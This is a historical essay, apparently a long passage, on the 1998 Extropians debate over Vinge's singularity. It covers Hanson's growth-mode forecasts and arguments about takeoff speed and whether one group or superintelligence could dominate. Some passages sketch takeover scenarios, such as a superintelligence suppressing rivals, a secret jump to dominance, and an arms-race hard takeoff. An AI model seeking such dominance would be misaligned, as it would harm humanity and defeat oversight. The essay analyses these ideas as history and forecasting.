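Hanson tried two ways of combining the growth modes. The simpler one adds them up, as if an old economy and a new one grew side by side without affecting each other. The new one is tiny at first, but it grows faster and eventually makes up most of the total. This version needed four terms, one of which had no obvious historical meaning. Hanson preferred the second version, which has three modes and lets each transition be sharp or gradual. In this version the change to farming was sharp, which he thought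 made sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor. The change to industry was very gradual, since industry and farming helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time when the modes simply add up | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

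In the preferred version, farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson also compared hunting with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and found that hunting grew about 152 times as fast. To project the next mode, he divided industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios, which gave doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks.

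The simpler version gives a much wider range of doubling times. Dividing its 15 years by the four earlier speedups yields about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, close to the range Hanson had announced in June 1998. The preferred version had the same number of adjustable parameters, and its squared error was only 8.5 percent smaller. Hanson called its estimate "remarkably precise", but much of that precision comes from choosing one formula over another that fitted the data nearly as well.

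In September 1998, Finney summarized the paper as pointing to a doubling time of two years within the next few decades, perhaps with something more dramatic a few years later. Doubling times in weeks came with the revisions of spring 2000, so the list members who argued about the singularity in September 1998 were not arguing about a two-week economy. In the abstract of the last version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998), Hanson wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time of "days, not years".

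Hanson repeated the forecast for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, he expected growth to speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy that doubled every 15 years would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those numbers, however, gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time in the older paper.

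### Fast growth without a sudden jump

Hanson's growth forecast is extreme, despite his reputation as a gradualist. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow a thousandfold in less than six months. In the June model, growth that fast would require savings at 99.9 percent of the limit.

Hanson also worked out what such a transition to a new growth mode might look like if its effects first became noticeable in 2041. In 2040 the new mode would raise the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value, so growth of 5 percent a year would become at most 5.02 percent. The next year it would be 5.3 percent, which few people would find alarming. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

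Hanson doubted that a single invention could lift the economy to a new level almost at once, or that one group could leave everyone else behind. Nothing he had written ruled out a much higher growth rate shared by a whole economy of competing firms and people. He disputed Vinge's timing in the symposium that year, but on September 27 he told the list that he had never said the singularity would not happen, only that its supporters had not clarified what it was or made a coherent case for it. He thought his own trendline was the strongest case he had heard. When he revised the paper eighteen months later, he told the list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) that he basically predicted a singularity in the next century.

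### How far the past can support the forecast

Three growth modes have only two transitions between them, with ratios of 246 and 144. A third ratio compares animal brains with economic output, which Hanson admitted were not directly comparable. The first two ratios are similar enough to be interesting, but two are too few to predict whether the next would be 150, 10 or 1.

For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. De Long had calculated early output from population by assuming a link between population growth and income, so the ancient part of the series is mostly a rough estimate of population. Hanson fitted a steady growth rate to these points, but many other histories would fit them too, including long stagnation interrupted by bursts of growth.

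In a discussion of his *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel thought that if growth had not accelerated smoothly, each earlier era had most likely been a hard-to-describe mess with a rough ceiling on growth. Roodman, whose own model has growth accelerating continuously, objected there that Hanson had not specified how random errors entered his model, which makes it hard to say that one curve fits better than another. Roodman still found it plausible that growth speeds up in episodes. In 2000, the year of Hanson's last revisions, the physicists Johansen and Sornette fitted a different curve to similar data in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Their curve grew faster than exponentially and reached infinity around 2052.

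Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than dates. The dates also depend heavily on how he measured the length of a mode. If industry had lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another measure of length gave him 2067 and 2075.

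Growth since Hanson wrote provides a second test. In the preferred version, the economy of 2000 was still halfway through its slow change to industry, so growth should have kept speeding up toward a doubling time of 6.3 years. Its parameters imply an average doubling time of about 13 years from 2000 to 2019, enough for output to grow 2.7-fold. By Roodman's figures, output only doubled. The simpler version, with a doubling time of 15 years, was somewhat closer but also too fast. This doesn't refute the idea of a coming growth mode, but it is evidence against the 6.3-year doubling time from which Hanson calculated his figure of two weeks.

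It is also unclear how much the shifts to farming and industry reveal about the effects of machine intelligence. Hanson himself, arguing against Vinge, pointed out that growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster. The earlier transitions are evidence that growth can rise a hundredfold without better minds, but they leave open what better minds would add.

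Finney had said that it was hard to give the trend much credence without a model of why such changes occur. Hanson replied that he gave it "substantial credence", though a model would help. He suggested that growth was limited by how quickly the labor force could grow, and that uploads or AIs would remove that limit because people could manufacture them. Growth would then depend on how quickly each worker became more productive, perhaps as fast as hardware improved. Another list member, Max Rasmussen, thought that workers' ability to learn mattered more than their number. Hanson agreed that smarter workers were contributing more to growth at the time, but he was looking for something that could change the growth rate, and nobody knew how to make people learn much faster.

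This mechanism is more persuasive than the trend, and it gives a slower forecast. An economy that kept pace with hardware would double every year or two, and the mechanism doesn't explain a doubling time of two weeks. Hanson nevertheless preferred the trend as evidence. In October 1999 he told the list that he found such curve fitting much more informative than speculation about nanotechnology and AI, at least for the near term. He thought it was probably safe to project one or two more growth modes, but "presumptuous" to project dozens.

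### Whether anyone can forecast past the singularity

Some list members rejected this kind of forecast. In July 1998 Clemmensen wrote that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. When Hanson asked why not, Clemmensen listed possible motives. A superintelligence that wanted to become smarter quickly might turn the solar system into a computer. One that decided humanity was wonderful as it was might go into hiding and suppress all its rivals, and one that wanted to die might switch itself off. Clemmensen saw no rational way to weigh these possibilities against one another, and was not sure that human ideas about motives would apply.

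Eugene Leitl, another regular, agreed. Hanson asked whether they meant that forecasts about 2098 made in 1998 were no better than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. Leitl answered, "Essentially, yes." Hanson then proposed six things to forecast about that ancestor's descendants in 2098, including their number, body mass, age at death and most common religion. A forecaster in 1998 would assign different probabilities to these than one in 1898 would, if only by allowing for a wider range of outcomes. A rational forecaster who knew more should therefore do better, even if they could not rule anything out.

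Leitl went through the six questions and doubted that their words would still mean anything, answering the last with "'Religion'?" Clemmensen called Hanson's point "True, but not very helpful." That seems fair to say of the six questions. Knowing more should improve a forecast on average, but perhaps by too little to be useful.

Hanson answered more fully on July 20. He wrote that people who understood banking or art already knew things that would help them forecast banking or art after a singularity, even if nobody had put that knowledge into equations. He added that people in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people had in 1898, and would probably know still more in ten years. He saw "no cliff beyond which we know *nothing*", because insight grew gradually.

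Leitl replied that most past predictions now looked ludicrous, and that long forecasts were dangerous because they gave people the illusion that they could plan. Hanson thought this missed the point, because predictions always get harder the further ahead they reach. He asked Leitl for an argument that there was a special date after which they became much harder than distance alone would make them. Leitl had said that gods were incomprehensible by definition, since a posthuman whose actions Leitl could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson answered that there was a vast region between a wind-up toy and the incomprehensible, and asked why, on that definition, anyone should expect gods at all.

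Hanson had offered the list a mathematical paper on how humanity's descendants might spread through space. Clemmensen's better objection was that the paper assumed many competing superintelligences. If there was only one, banking would probably be irrelevant to it. Hanson suspected this was the key to their disagreement. He was puzzled by the idea of a single entity with no replication or variation in any of its parts. He expected selection to shape the future as it had shaped human cultures, which also had a good deal of control over their own values.

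Economics can help predict how a world of many competitors would develop, whatever they are made of. As another list member, Peter McCluskey, pointed out, matter and energy would still be scarce, and nothing could expand faster than light. Those limits would also apply to a single mind that controlled everything, but a forecaster could infer very little from prices and competition about what it would do within them. Which of these worlds to expect depends partly on how fast a singularity unfolds, because rivals need time to catch up with whoever is first. Hanson's growth forecasts assume that rivals would have enough time.

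## The commentators who expected gradual change, 1998

In August 1998 Hanson turned from his own forecasts to Vinge's and announced the symposium to the Extropians list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998). He had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each, and 13 had done so.

Hanson invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, and I. J. Good, who had proposed the intelligence explosion. None of them commented, so Hanson was the only economist in the symposium.

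Hanson (1998, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*) arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every list message with "singularity" in its subject line during the open discussion in September. Vinge had warned that teaching might make his replies slow or brief. Hanson (1998, *Singularity discussion has begun*) asked people to pick a few central issues, clarify their claims before debating them, and offer evidence instead of declaring beliefs. He was both editor and participant, and promised to say in each message which role he was in. In November, Chislenko (1998, *ANNOUNCE*) reported that the web magazine *Extropy Online* had published the comments, Vinge's replies and some of the list messages. A 2013 anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprinted the discussion under the names of eight commentators.

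Hanson saw timing as the central issue. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might appear, and make the world unrecognizable, if their descendants kept improving technology for another billion years. Vinge expected superhuman AI within decades and an unrecognizable world within a few years after that.

Max More, Hanson and several others expected slower change. Some of their objections concern how fast intelligence could grow. Other objections concern how quickly a superintelligence could change anything outside its own computer, and these would apply even if one appeared overnight.

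### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Vinge had found that most people balked at human-level AI but readily accepted the rest of his story. More, by contrast, had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned two assumptions he found in Vinge's essay. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. The other was that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of its arrival.

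Max More granted that faster hardware would easily turn a human-level AI into a very fast one, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. But he thought this fast mind would still have limited imagination and a limited ability to follow long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get slower minds to cooperate. He thought a handful of such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no sudden break.

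More thought it would be much harder to make a better mind than a faster one. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to raise anyone above it, so he doubted that an AI of the same ability would do better. The AI might think faster than any one scientist, but scientists could make up for that by dividing the work among themselves. He concluded that faster thinking would not matter much without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that enormous improvements might take "years or decades or even centuries".

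Adding people can't replace faster thinking when every step depends on the one before. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human one could do a thousand years of consecutive thinking in a year, while cognitive science in 1998 was about forty years old. The failure of human scientists so far is therefore weak evidence about what much faster ones could do. The time experiments take is a better reason to doubt that progress would be fast, but an AI studying its own program could run many of its experiments on a computer, and faster hardware would shorten those too.

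More gave reasons to expect a slow first step to superintelligence, but he did not argue that progress would stay slow. He conceded that once superintelligence existed, the next level should be easier to develop, just as humans are better placed than any animal to build something smarter than themselves.

Hanson thought many people imagined a single engineer working to make itself 1 percent smarter. They treated intelligence as a multiplier that shortened every mental task, and assumed that each 1 percent gain would be as hard as the last. Under those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

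Hanson's reply was the easiest-first argument. If the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, the remaining ones are harder, and the extra difficulty can offset the extra intelligence. He gave four examples:

- Students get smarter as they learn, and they also learn how to learn. But schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so further schooling eventually adds less and less to a person's productivity.
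- Factory workers get faster with practice, but the improvement slows down, typically following a power law. If each doubling of total output cuts the time per item by 20 percent, for example, the first item might take 100 hours, the second 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.
- Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, as people found better ways to think and teach. They had risen steadily, without speeding up.
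- Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but chips had kept improving at the same pace. "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder," he wrote.

The chip example is the best of these because it involves a real feedback loop, which Finney and Sullivan also described. The IQ example is the weakest. IQ tests score people relative to others, so a steady rise in points doesn't show how much more productive anyone became. Students and factory workers improve within a design they cannot change, since a student, for example, cannot rebuild the brain that does the learning. An AI that could redesign itself might find new easy gains each time it ran out of old ones, at least for a while.

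As with Yudkowsky's doublings, the outcome depends on how much harder each step gets. Hanson gave no figure for his imaginary engineer, but suppose its first 1 percent gain in intelligence takes a month. If every later step is equally hard, the engineer doubles its intelligence in a little over four years, doubles it again in about two more, and reaches infinite intelligence less than eight and a half years from the start. If each step is 1 percent harder than the one before, every doubling takes almost six years. If each step is 2 percent harder, the first doubling takes more than eight years and the second almost seventeen. A difference in difficulty too small to notice from month to month therefore determines whether growth explodes or slows down. Hanson's examples make it likely that steps get harder, but they don't establish how much harder they would get for an AI.

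Another commentator, Mitchell Porter, wanted someone to work out such consequences properly. He proposed explicit models relating the difficulty of increasing intelligence to the economic, informational and mental resources of whoever was doing it, though he warned that bad inputs would produce bad results ("Garbage In, Garbage Out").

Sandberg's 2009 survey of models covers several that bear on Hanson's argument. In one, research depends on existing knowledge and on capital, such as laboratories and computers. Suppose the pace of discovery rises with knowledge to the power 0.5 and with capital to the power 0.6. If only knowledge grows, discovery speeds up too slowly to explode, as Hanson would expect. But new knowledge also makes the economy richer, and people invest part of the extra output in research capital. The powers then add up to more than 1, and growth explodes even with a fixed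 number of researchers. So improvements can come faster even as they get harder to find, if people invest enough in new research equipment. Sandberg concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

Hanson also denied that progress needed superintelligence to continue. Vinge had imagined that without it, programs would never exceed a certain complexity. Hanson answered that groups of people already understood things that no single member understood, and managed systems too complex for any one of them. For similar reasons, he rejected the comparison between people facing superhumans and goldfish facing people. Goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought, while people can learn about quite alien minds if someone explains them in enough detail.

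### Curves that level off

Alexander Chislenko, who later announced the publication of the symposium, no longer believed in a single moment when development would speed up infinitely or break. He had noticed that people kept changing which curve they cared about. They started with population, and when its growth slowed, they plotted energy use, which slowed too. Then they turned to expansion into space, and later to computer memory and speed.

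Chislenko thought that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often something "just about to peak". In his view, all of history then looks to them like preparation for that one explosion, and they forget that they were equally excited about something else before. He remembered calculating with his son when the boy would reach the size of a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

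That is a good objection to anyone who relies on a graph alone. Vinge accepted it as a general point, but replied that computing deserved special attention because powerful computers might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. Good's argument doesn't depend on a graph either, since it rests on what a machine able to design machines could do. Computing power also kept growing long after 1998, so Chislenko's rule would have been a poor way to decide when to stop watching it.

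His more fundamental objection was that if programmers could already imitate a small insect, having a million times the memory and speed in 40 years would only get them "a lot of very fast insects". Going further would require better design methods, which would have to come from either slow humans or automatic evolution. He thought evolution inside a computer was promising, but expected it to be slow where each trial took a long time, as with a spaceship's controls, or where failure would be dangerous, as in a nuclear power plant.

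Vinge imagined something similar in his reply to More. He suggested that in a future without a singularity, analysts in 2050 might explain the failure by "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so even if hardware kept doubling every two years, software would improve only in a straight line. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but suggested watching how programmers built their largest systems. If they kept to conventional software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, but if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way. The neural networks behind today's AI fit the description of unpredictable, biological methods fairly well.

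Peter McCluskey thought the idea of a singularity could usefully jolt ordinary people who expected steady change into expecting an S-shaped curve instead. But he thought the mathematical sound of the word encouraged enthusiasts, the "people with more apocalyptic tendencies", to expect a square wave, in which the world jumps from one level to another at once. He proposed calling it "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence", and agreed that the greatest weakness of his own word was its suggestion that something became infinite.

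An S-curve can still be very steep. On a standard S-curve, a technology takes a little over six of its early doubling times to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. That is 63 years if it starts out doubling every ten years, but less than seven weeks if it starts out doubling every week. McCluskey was right that real growth has to level off, but this limits how far a transformation can go and has little bearing on how long it takes.

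The same is true of part of Gregory Benford's comment. Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, wrote that a "simple resistive term" could make any singularity non-singular. In physics this means adding something like friction to an equation, so that a quantity that would have become infinite levels off instead. But a weak resistance may have little effect until very late. For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1, grows in proportion to its own square, and would become infinite after exactly one year. With a resistance that eventually stops it at 1,000, it still reaches 900 within about three days of the one-year mark.

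### Fast minds in a slow world

Benford's idea of resistance went beyond the equation. He argued that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power and support would interrupt any group that tried to pull away. Most people would take no part and might barely notice. Those who did pull away would still need physical necessities, have to protect those necessities from an envious and "outraged humanity", and depend on other people for physical power.

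Vinge disagreed only with the last point. He thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on whoever stayed behind. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at Caltech, responded to Benford's comment in a September list message by asking what would happen if a superintelligence could get around all the resistance, and why the rest of humanity could not follow once an interruption was over. He did find Benford's comment useful in suggesting that there might be one timescale for an individual who goes through a singularity and another for larger groups, and that people should argue for each separately. For example, someone could change beyond recognition in a month while most of the world took fifty years.

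In his own comment, Nielsen questioned whether AI would dominate everything humans care about. He wrote that superintelligent machines might want different resources from humans, much as humans and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth.

More's second objection was the fullest argument that the world would change slowly even if a mind improved quickly. The idea that superintelligence would transform everything overnight, he wrote, "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist." He argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would speed up the economy somewhat but would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organizations around it. He gave the example of office computers, which businesses had used for decades, though productivity had only recently begun to improve as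 companies reorganized their work around them.

Max More thought the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He expected that one or a few would not accelerate the economy much. But he thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer links between humans and machines, in which case it could spread widely and have a larger effect. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote, adding that he would tighten his seatbelt in case he was wrong. He discussed the subject again with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), and published an essay called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in June 2025.

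The computer example fits the record well, since US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, decades after large companies had bought their first computers. But those companies had to wait for their managers and staff to change how they worked. A superintelligence able to run a whole company could start a new one and leave the old ones to catch up or fail. Vinge made a related point in his reply to Sandberg. He expected new technology to become so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it, even where they had invested heavily in the old kind.

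More's case also depends on which technologies come first. He conceded that physical change might be fast if "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" already existed when superintelligence appeared. A superintelligence might then need very little from anyone, instead of having to order parts, hire people and wait for deliveries.

Finney, like More, expected society to have trouble keeping up. He suggested on the list that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, causing a "social shear" in which some people pushed forward, others hung back, and still others tried to hold society together. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this. People had always had many more ideas than they could put into practice, and the speed at which they could absorb change was a limit on growth. If so, better ideas alone would not help much. But that limit came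 from human managers, workers and customers, and it would loosen as machines took over their jobs.

Hanson argued in his comment that faster thinking would raise output once and leave the economy's growth rate unchanged. He knew of little support in the economics literature for any simple, direct link between growth rates and either intelligence or clock speed. He conceded that growth might speed up as the world economy got larger, so the jump in output might also raise the growth rate. But he argued that this effect had been at work for thousands of years and gave no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend.

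Hanson added on the list that computers had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that there might not yet be enough computing power to matter, and that simulations might have little effect until they were good enough. Nobody could test Finney's explanation in 1998, so the two men could draw opposite conclusions from the same record.

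The literature supports Hanson less than his comment suggests. Sandberg found that economists seemed to avoid "unrealistic" explosive growth by choosing equations that ruled it out. Michael Kremer's well-known 1993 model did allow it. In that model, more people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people, so growth keeps speeding up and population reaches infinity at a finite date. If a factory could produce new researchers, a loop like this could run much faster than it ever did when people had to be born and raised.

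Hanson recognized part of this. In the same comment, he expected spurts of growth from easy modifications to uploads and from the end of biological limits on how quickly human-type workers could reproduce. His single push is a poor description of a machine that does research and can help make more machines like itself, though it is a reasonable description of a better calculator.

### Whether one group could pull ahead

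Sandberg asked who would benefit from this growth. His comment developed from a February 1998 list message in which he worried that exponential change would make differences grow exponentially. Someone with good intelligence-enhancing equipment could earn enough to buy better equipment, while a slightly less bright neighbor would also improve but keep falling further behind.

He wrote a small model to explore this. Each of *N* groups has a level of technology, *Y*, which grows at the rate *k* and also gains from what all the groups share:

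change in *Y* = *kY* + *l*(*S* − *NmY*)

Here *S* is the total for all groups, *l* measures how readily technology spreads, and *m* measures how much a group loses by sharing. The difference between any two groups grows at the rate *k* − *lmN*. If a group loses nothing by sharing, as when people post their results on the internet, the difference grows at the full rate *k*, however much the leaders share. Sandberg took this to mean that the gap would probably widen, and that envy and tension would rise well before anyone became superhuman.

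The model also has a more comforting implication that he doesn't mention in his message. The table applies the model to two groups, one starting ten times as advanced as the other. Sharing is free, *k* is 10 percent a year and *l* is 5 percent.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Difference | Leader's multiple of follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 52.9 | 28.4 | 24.5 | 1.9 |
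| 20 | 333.5 | 267.0 | 66.5 | 1.25 |

The difference grows more than sevenfold, as Sandberg found, but the leader's advantage shrinks from overwhelming superiority to 25 percent. In this model, the ratio always moves toward one as long as technology spreads at all. The ratio is probably a better measure than the difference of whether one group could dominate the others.

Two list members objected for other reasons. Philip Witham thought Sandberg had underrated the market economy as an equalizing force, and pointed to the growth of personal computers. Hanson praised the attempt but urged Sandberg to start from standard models of economic growth "rather than just making up functional forms". He hoped to learn that field better one day, and wished "some extropian type" would do so first. Nobody did, and within weeks he posted the argument about investment and impatience that became his June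 paper.

By the time of the symposium, Sandberg was more confident that technology would spread. New products seemed to be reaching the public faster than older ones had. Swedes had called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when few people besides the rich had one, but by 1998 a sizable share of the population did. Unlike most goods, information stays with the people who sell or teach it. Even a very advanced group could gain from trading with a less advanced one, if each specialized in what it did relatively well.

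Sandberg's most original argument was that a small group cannot get far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, no one can master all of it, so people specialize, and a complicated project needs experts from many fields. A small group that hired all the experts it lacked would no longer be small. Sandberg guessed that to keep developing indefinitely without outside help, a group would have to be somewhere between the size of a small nation and that of the entire world economy.

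That argument works well for human experts, who take decades to train. If an AI could learn any specialty and make copies of itself, one company with enough computers might have all the experts it needed. The minimum size of a self-sufficient group would then depend on how much hardware and manufacturing the group controlled. Sandberg noted that he had made few assumptions about enhanced intelligence. He expected it to speed up growth greatly, but also to help technology spread, and he could not tell which effect would be stronger.

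Sandberg also considered "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Such a technology would have to be almost impossible to resist, even by hiding or infiltration. Its owner would need a large enough lead to detect and prevent every rival project, and would have to be willing to use it despite the risk of desperate counterattacks. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions. Sandberg thought superintelligence and nanotechnology probably would not either, because there would be earlier research, prototypes and competing groups.

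In February he had identified an exception, which was that a group able to plan a jump ahead in secret might become dominant before anyone had time to react. He therefore wanted the leading players to demand openness from one another. Competition between groups does not remove this danger if change is fast enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. A lead of that length would matter much more in a faster transition, as Drexler argued about nanotechnology.

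## Vinge, Bostrom and the case for sudden change, 1998

Three people made most of the arguments for a sudden transition in 1998, each with a different machine in mind. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of small processors, Bostrom imagined human minds running on computers the size of a sugar cube, and Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrote itself.

### Vinge's reason for expecting speed

Vinge replied to all 13 comments before the list discussion opened. He answered More's doubts about speed by referring him to what he had told Bostrom. Vinge had written that "verticality", Bostrom's word for extremely fast development, was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. Hanson quoted this passage to the list on September 7.

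Vinge based his view on an analogy from his 1993 essay. People had outpaced natural selection by running through outcomes in their heads, and computers would run such simulations faster still. He expected the new jump to look vertical compared with the human phase. In his replies he added that he imagined one or two more phases after that, though he called this "a frail and indefensible conjecture".

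The two jumps in this analogy are less alike than Vinge suggested. Humans got ahead of natural selection by testing ideas in a new way, which did not require faster neurons. The jump from humans to computers, as he described it, is only a gain in speed. A simulation is also limited by what its builder knows. The trials of natural selection take place in the real world, so they can't get the physics wrong, but an engineer who simulates a bridge still needs someone to measure the strength of the steel.

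Vinge predicted a fast transition but told More that he hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be "ever so much safer". He enjoyed speculating about what superhumans might be like, and thought that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death", presumably because people would still have time to act on it.

He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race. He imagined two countries with military programs to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. As their spying improved, the race would shrink to a few final hours in which both sides took enormous risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. The danger comes as much from the two governments as from their machines, since either government could have used a longer lead to be more careful.

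He also suggested some signs that a singularity was on its way, besides the turn to biological methods in software. The most effective research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and some people would lose their jobs to technology without new ones appearing elsewhere. Such signs would be useful if they came years ahead, but a takeoff as hard as the one he expected could be over before government statistics recorded the job losses.

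### What Vinge thought most likely

On September 15 Vinge ranked the possibilities as if he were betting on them, which he called "really foolish now". Hanson forwarded the list the next day.

| Rank | Outcome | Speed, according to Vinge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superhuman intelligence in "fine-grained" distributed systems | Very hard takeoff |
| 2 | No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity | None |
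| 3 (tie) | Amplification of human intelligence | Slow to develop, then perhaps explosive |
| 3 (tie) | "Metaman" | Probably a very gentle takeoff |

Vinge seems to have used "fine-grained distribution" to mean a huge number of small processors working together. He attached an essay to his symposium replies that describes a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. The nodes would merge, split and share what they knew, much as bacteria exchange genes, so that even the losers of a competition would contribute to later solutions. He did not explain why such a system should take off so quickly. One possible reason is that, if new software were enough to turn existing processors into a superhuman mind, nobody would have to wait for new hardware to be built.

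The second entry is "Murphy's Counterpoint", a world in which better hardware does little to improve software. Vinge therefore thought that if superhuman intelligence did not arrive very suddenly, it would most likely not arrive at all. But he gave no probabilities, and with at least five entries on his list (the last was an ellipsis), the hard takeoff could have ranked first with a probability of only about one in five.

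Vinge agreed that amplifying human intelligence might be slow at first, but he warned that it could advance without the public noticing, through research that seemed unrelated. In a 1993 book, Gregory Stock used the term "Metaman" to describe humanity and its machines as a single growing organism. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said this version of the singularity happened centuries ago.

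Damien Sullivan had argued much the same on the list two days before the ranking. He argued that companies were already superhuman, since no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions drew on far more prior thought than one brain could hold. He thought direct links between brains would transform individual lives but leave the process above that level much the same. People might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest increase in GNP. If that is right, how fast a singularity seems depends on what the observer measures as well as whose time they use.

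Vinge later gave a talk on how the singularity might fail to happen, which Brand summarized in *Non-Singularity scenarios*. Vinge still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome of the next few decades, and he still expected AIs to pass human abilities "with shocking suddenness".

### Do faster processors mean faster progress?

By September 7 Vinge had mostly persuaded Hanson that "unknowable" was not meant literally, which left timing as the main dispute. Hanson credited Vinge with admitting that the transition might be slow, but thought he still needed an argument that it would be fast. Hanson tried to restate Vinge's reason in one line, as the claim that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster.

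He answered this with his two objections from history, that progress had sped up for millennia without faster brains and had hardly sped up in a century of faster computers. He added that even if processor speed did matter, Vinge would still have to say how much.

The first objection shows that progress has other causes, but faster processors could still be one of them, as Finney said in his reply that day. He also thought Hanson had oversimplified Vinge's idea, because computer simulations could be larger and more detailed than anything a person could imagine, as well as faster. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion the year before and could examine billions of positions without a mistake. Chess is a favorable case for computers, though, because its rules are completely known.

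Finney answered the second objection by suggesting that computers might have to pass a threshold before they made a difference. He expected them to supply most of the world's combined brain and computer power within a few decades. As an illustration (not Finney's), suppose all human problem-solving stays at 100 units, while computers start at 1 unit and double every two years.

| Year | Humans | Computers | Total | Average yearly growth of the total over the previous decade |
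|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 132 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 100 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 24% |
| 30 | 100 | 32,768 | 32,868 | 40% |

In the decade before year 0, the computers become 32 times as powerful, but the total barely changes. Hanson was pointing to this same pattern, so it is not evidence against Finney. Hanson could not easily object to the arithmetic, because the simpler version of his own growth model also added a small, fast-growing economy to a large, slow-growing one. But the example also supports Hanson's reply. Growth levels off at 41 percent a year, which means doubling every two years, and Hanson was not sure that would be fast enough for Vinge. For growth to exceed that rate, the computers would have to speed up their own improvement.

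Yudkowsky joined in the next day and wrote that, all else being equal, progress was "obviously" proportional to processor speed. He argued that computers had made little difference so far because they weren't intelligent, and that their speed would count once they were. He thought Finney's comparison of total computing power with total brainpower was irrelevant, since a single well-designed mind with the power of ten brains might be enough to start a singularity.

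Yudkowsky put his main condition in parentheses. Either problem-solving had to be the main bottleneck, or the tools for changing the physical world had to work as fast as the minds using them. If either was true, minds running a million times faster would cut a 15-year doubling time to eight minutes. Otherwise, those minds would spend most of their time waiting. Almost all of More's case for slow change had consisted of reasons to doubt this condition.

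Finney was not sure that economic growth would remain a good measure of progress once "social shear" set in, and he warned that shear often ends catastrophically. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that there was already a gap between new ideas and their use, but expected it to disappear because positive feedback usually pushes things to one extreme. He wrote that nanotechnology controlled by a superhuman mind would take over the whole world or none of it, "*not* just the rich parts".

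That might be true of a technology controlled by one mind that wanted to spread it, but it is a poor general rule about positive feedback. Every new telephone made the others more useful, yet rich countries had telephones for generations before most people in poor countries did.

### More than two thousand years in a day

Bostrom offered a more definite mechanism. In his symposium comment, he named superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology as the two most important future technologies. He didn't know which would come first, but he thought either would soon lead to the other.

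Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. If nanotechnology came first, it would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain, which would leave the problem of software. Bostrom guessed that with enough hardware, researchers using methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms would succeed fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. If they failed, people might upload human brains. If uploading also proved impossible, the singularity would be delayed.

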